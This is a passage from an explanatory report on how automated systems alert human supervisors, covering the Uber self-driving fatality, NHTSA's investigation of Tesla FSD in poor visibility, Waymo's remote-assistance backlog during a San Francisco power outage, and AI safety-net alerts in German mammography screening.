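| 0.2 | An alert sounds, and the car starts to slow gently |
| 0.02 | The operator starts to steer |

The system detected Herzberg early enough but had trouble predicting where she would go, because it based each prediction on the label it had given her. It predicted that a "vehicle" would keep to its lane and an "other" object would stay still. Each time the label changed, it also stopped using her earlier positions, which would have shown that she was moving across the road. It never labelled her a pedestrian, because Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

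Once the system recognised the emergency, it held back its response for one second, during which the car travelled about 18 metres. Uber had added this delay because the software sometimes detected hazards that didn't exist, and a false alarm could make the car brake violently. The delay worked like the persistence rules described earlier, but lasted one second instead of 0.2 seconds.

After the delay, the system still didn't brake hard. Uber had designed it to do so only if hard braking could prevent the collision. Otherwise it would sound an alert, slow gently and leave further action to the operator. According to *Blind Spot*, a short account of the crash from DeepLearning.AI, the car was travelling at 40 mph when the system detected the danger. If it had immediately braked at 7 m/s², it would have hit Herzberg at roughly 11 mph instead of 39 mph.

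The alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for the operator to act. She had been looking down towards her phone and looked up about a second before the crash. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause and found that an attentive operator would likely have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It also blamed Uber for supervising its operators poorly and not guarding against their complacency. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber had cut the crew of its test cars from two people to one less than five months before the crash.

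A car braking at 7 m/s² from 45 mph needs 29 metres to stop, a distance it covers in 1.4 seconds at constant speed. The meta-analysis in an earlier section found an average takeover time of 2.72 seconds, so a driver with that takeover time would have needed an alert about 4.2 seconds before impact to stop in time. That was 1.4 seconds after the first detection, when the label had changed only once or twice. An alert 3.8 seconds before impact, as the label began to flicker, would have cut the same driver's impact speed to about 22 mph.

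The changing label was a sign of uncertainty that could have triggered an alert. But such an alert would also have sounded for many distant objects, whose labels often change harmlessly.

Uber changed its software after the crash and told the NTSB that the new version would have identified Herzberg correctly and started braking more than 4 seconds before the original impact. Uber ran this test itself on a scene it already knew, so the result is little evidence of how the software would handle an unfamiliar one. Uber also began leaving Volvo's collision warning and automatic emergency braking on while its own system was driving, which the NTSB regarded as a useful second layer of protection.

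### Tesla's degradation detection system

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a Level 2 system, uses only cameras to detect what is on the road. When Tesla began dropping radar in mid-2021, it introduced a degradation detection system, which is meant to recognise when the cameras can't see well and warn the driver.

The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), began investigating in October 2024. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) lists four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, one of which killed a pedestrian. By 18 March 2026, NHTSA had counted nine crashes, still with one death, and had moved the investigation to its second stage, an engineering analysis covering about 3.2 million vehicles. It had also begun looking at six more recent incidents.

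NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which opened the second stage, reports that in the crashes reviewed, FSD either did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras or alerted the driver only immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each, FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

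In these crashes the monitor and the detector failed together, possibly because both depend on the same cameras. Radar could have provided a separate check. NHTSA has asked Tesla for everything related to an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us", whose contents are not public.

Tesla started to develop an update on 28 June 2024, seven months after the fatal crash and one day after reporting it to NHTSA. According to Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it, though it would not necessarily have prevented them. In March 2026 NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

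Nobody can calculate a rate of missed alerts from these nine crashes, because there are no public figures for how often FSD encountered glare, fog or dust, or for how often it warned the driver in time. The number of crashes is also uncertain. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying crashes consistently, and NHTSA believes some went unreported as a result.

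### What NHTSA asked Tesla

On 2 July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 numbered requests in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). Several are for the information an outsider would need to judge an alert threshold.

| Request | What NHTSA wants | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | Times from the first sight of an obscurity to its recognition, the alert and the handover | The driver's lead time |
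| 13 | The confidence threshold that triggers each alert, and whether the driver can suppress it | How cautious the system is |
| 14 | The reasons for changing an alert from red to yellow and removing its chime in 2024 | Whether Tesla tested the effect on drivers |
| 15 | Counts of true and false positives and negatives, cut-offs, and the number of fog, glare and dust examples in the data | How often the monitor misses bad visibility |
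| 16 | Changes made to reduce false braking in poor visibility, and their side effects | What Tesla gave up to get fewer false alarms |

The counts in Request 15 cover both the original monitor and its replacement. Suppose one of them correctly flagged 900 cases of poor visibility, missed 100, wrongly flagged 500 clear cases and correctly gave no alert in 98,500 others. It would have missed 10 percent of the cases of poor visibility, and 36 percent of its alerts would have been false. But an alert half a second before a crash could count as a true positive, so NHTSA also needs the times in Request 7.

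The change to the "FSD Degraded" alert could be defended as a form of graded alerting, with sound kept for emergencies. But a driver who isn't looking at the screen may not notice a silent yellow message. In the earlier meta-analysis, sound or vibration saved drivers 1.41 seconds, enough time for a car at 25 m/s to travel 35 metres. NHTSA has asked for any studies Tesla did before making the change.

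The letter also compares Tesla's warnings with its advertising. Tesla posted that the supervised system "can drive in whiteout conditions", and its chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote that FSD "can operate in all conditions" in reply to a post about fog, rain and direct sunlight. When a driver asked about texting while using it, Musk answered yes, depending on the surrounding traffic. NHTSA suspects that drivers in the nine crashes didn't know that the cameras were struggling or that they were expected to intervene. Drivers who have read that the system works in all conditions have less reason to take a yellow message seriously.

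In April 2025, Tesla stated that a technique called "direct photon-counting" eliminates the degradation that glare causes in its cameras. NHTSA has asked which cars have it and what tests support the claim. Tesla states in a footnote on its website that the driver must supervise the system and that it does not make the car autonomous.

Most of Tesla's detailed answers remain secret. Its entire reply to an earlier set of questions was confidential, according to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025). In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2026), Tesla argued that publishing data on eight incidents would reveal how its software works and cause "substantial competitive harm".

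Tesla's answers to the July letter were due on 12 August 2026. Tesla asked for more time on eight requests, and NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) moved the deadline for those to 23 September. They include request 13, about the threshold, and request 16, about reducing false alarms. The answers about the chime and the error counts were still due in August. NHTSA does not appear to have published any of Tesla's answers since, and it has not announced a recall or a conclusion.

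An alert also depends on someone being awake to receive it. On 13 October 2026 a Tesla drove into a closed section of motorway in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked police car, seriously injuring two officers. The driver reportedly told investigators that he had been asleep with FSD on. Investigators had not confirmed that FSD was active and, according to Digital Trends, had not linked the crash to poor visibility.

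### Waymo's outage in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a power failure hit nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo's driverless cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but sometimes a car first sends a remote assistant a request to confirm this choice.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals on the day of the outage. The outage also caused a spike in requests for confirmation and then a backlog. Some cars waited for answers and added to the congestion. Waymo paused its service, told the cars to pull over and brought them back to their depots in waves.

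Here the system did call a person, and the cars' decisions were mostly correct, but the alerts failed because too many arrived at once.

The number of people that requests keep busy is:

people occupied = cars × requests per car per hour × seconds per request / 3,600

Waymo reported about 70 assistants on duty for 3,000 cars. It has not published a request rate or an average handling time, so the table covers several request rates and uses an assumed handling time of 30 seconds per request.

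| Requests per car per hour | Requests per hour, whole fleet | People occupied |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,000 | 25 |
| 2.8 | 8,400 | 70 |
| 5 | 15,000 | 125 |

At one request per car per hour, 45 of the 70 assistants would be free on average. At five requests per car, the assistants could answer only 8,400 of the 15,000 hourly requests, and the queue would grow by 110 a minute. After ten minutes 1,100 requests would be waiting, and a car that sent a request then would get an answer about eight minutes later. A queue can also form below the limit of 2.8 requests per car per hour, since requests don't arrive evenly.

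Not all of the fleet was in San Francisco. If the outage affected 1,000 cars and all 70 assistants were free to help them, the assistants could handle at most 8.4 requests per car per hour, or about one every seven minutes. A car crossing a district where the traffic lights were out might reach several of them in that time.

A second calculation suggests that the number of assistants wasn't the only problem. If all 7,000 crossings had needed a 30-second check, the checks would have taken 58 hours in total. Spread evenly over six hours, about ten people could have done that work. So either the requests came in short bursts, or they took much longer than 30 seconds, or many came from stuck cars that aren't in the count of successful crossings.

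In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith offers an explanation that fits, but labels it speculation. If a company lacks a good way to sort and assign requests, delays can grow well beyond what the staff shortage alone would cause. Some of the stopped Waymo cars were blocking others, so an assistant might have had to free one car before answering the next car's request would help. A queue that treats every car as independent would not put them in the right order.

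The cars' requests weren't independent either. The earlier estimate of one false alarm every 84 seconds per assistant assumed that 43 cars would request help at different times. A power failure causes hundreds of cars to request help at once, and sudden fog or a new type of road sign would do the same. Staffing for the average rate therefore leaves too few assistants when help matters most. A company has to staff for the busiest hour or make sure that a car can do something safe while it waits for an answer.

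Smith regards the second option as a test of a car's level of automation. A car qualifies as Level 4, which needs no person to fall back on, if it keeps moving safely or reaches a safe stop by itself while it waits. Smith argues that a car is closer to Level 3 if it simply stops in a traffic lane where a human driver would not.

Waymo's main remedy was to change when its cars request confirmation from a person. It had set up these checks out of caution in its early days, when its fleet was smaller, and they had worked in smaller outages. It is now giving the cars information about power failures so that they can cross dark junctions "more decisively". This has much the same effect as raising an alert threshold. It should shorten the queue, but it also removes a human check from some crossings, and Waymo has not published how many of the earlier checks caught a mistake.

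### What companies would not tell Senator Markey

The request rate in the capacity table is invented because no company discloses it. In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies (Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox) how often their remote assistants step in. All seven refused to answer, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026).

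Tesla and Waymo both called the figure a trade secret. According to the Swedish electronics news site etn.se, Waymo did disclose that a typical exchange lasts only seconds and that the car usually resolves the problem before the assistant replies. By the definition used here, most of Waymo's requests are then false alarms, though they do little harm because the car doesn't depend on the answer. They may also take little of the assistants' time, which would make the real capacity larger than the table suggests.

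Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, gave a less flattering reason for the secrecy. Futurism quotes her as saying the figures would show "how not-capable these systems really are". Markey also treats the rate as a measure of how autonomous the cars are.

The rate at which cars ask for help depends on the threshold for asking as well as on the car's ability, so it is only a partial measure of that ability. If two companies have identical detectors, but one asks for help at an uncertainty of 0.5 and the other at 0.8, the first will report more requests, although its cars may be safer. A low rate could mean that perception is excellent or that the system rarely detects its own mistakes. To interpret the rate, a regulator would also need to know the share of requests in which the operator's answer changed what the car did, how long cars waited, and how often a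 car made a mistake without asking for help.

Markey's office obtained figures for latency, the delay between car and assistant. Waymo reported 150 milliseconds one way for its US assistants and 250 for those in the Philippines, who make up half the workforce. May Mobility reported 100 to 140 on average and 500 at worst. Aurora and Tesla gave no figures. A quarter-second delay matters little when a car has stopped to ask a question, and a queue like the one in San Francisco delays it far longer. Latency matters more if the person steers the car remotely. Tesla allows this in rare cases at up to 10 mph. At that speed, a car moves 1.1 metres in 250 milliseconds.

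The person who answers can also be wrong. All seven companies assured Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous advice, but his office cites an NTSB investigation of a Waymo car that requested help, received incorrect information from a remote assistant, and then illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out. Waiting would have been better. Wrong answers like this lower r in the cost formula, and a company can measure their effect only by checking its assistants' answers afterwards.

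### Safety-net alerts in German breast screening

In German breast screening, two radiologists independently read each woman's X-rays. If either finds something suspicious, a group discusses the case and decides whether to recall her for more tests. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports what happened when 12 screening sites added an AI system to this routine. The study covered 463,094 women. For 260,739 of them, at least one radiologist used the system.

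The software scores each examination. It marks more than half as normal and a small share as highly suspicious, and leaves the rest unmarked. If a radiologist judges a highly suspicious examination to be normal, an alert called the safety net shows the suspicious region and prompts the radiologist to look again. The radiologist can then change the decision or keep it.

The system therefore sends an alert only when the score is above the threshold and the radiologist has reached a different conclusion. A radiologist who has already spotted the tumour never receives one, which keeps the number of alerts down. This is similar to asking for help only when an answer could change the plan. Because the alert comes after the radiologist's own judgment, that first judgment stays largely independent.

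| Stage | Examinations | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Read with AI support | 260,739 | |
| Safety net triggered | 3,959 | 1.5% |
| Radiologist accepted the alert | 1,077 | 27% |
| Woman recalled for tests | 541 | 50% |
| Cancer diagnosed | 204 | 38% |

About one alert in 19 led to a cancer diagnosis. Radiologists rejected nearly three quarters of the alerts, but they found 204 cancers by following up on the rest. The many false alarms did not lead them to ignore the alerts. A false alarm here requires a second look at a still image, and the radiologist can take as long as needed.

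The cancer detection rate was 6.7 per 1,000 women with the software and 5.7 without it, a difference of 17.6 percent after statistical adjustment. The recall rate did not rise (37.4 per 1,000 with the software, 38.3 without), so the extra cancers were not found by recalling more women.

The software also missed cancers. Radiologists sent 8,032 of the examinations it had marked as normal to the group discussion anyway, which led to 1,905 recalls and 20 cancer diagnoses. Only about 1 percent of these recalls found cancer, compared with 38 percent of those that followed an accepted alert, so the score separated the two groups well. But the software would never have shown an alert for those 20 cancers, which were found because radiologists looked closely at the examinations.

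The study has weaknesses as evidence for the alert itself. The radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the software, and the researchers could correct statistically only for differences they had measured. The software also combined the safety net with the marking of normal examinations, which could have given radiologists more time for the difficult ones. Some of the 204 cancers might have been found without the alert, because the second radiologist could have flagged the same woman.

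Radiologists rejected 2,882 alerts, and many of the women involved had no further tests at that point. Some may have had cancer. The researchers would have to follow these women for years and count the tumours that appeared between screenings to learn how many of the rejected alerts were correct.
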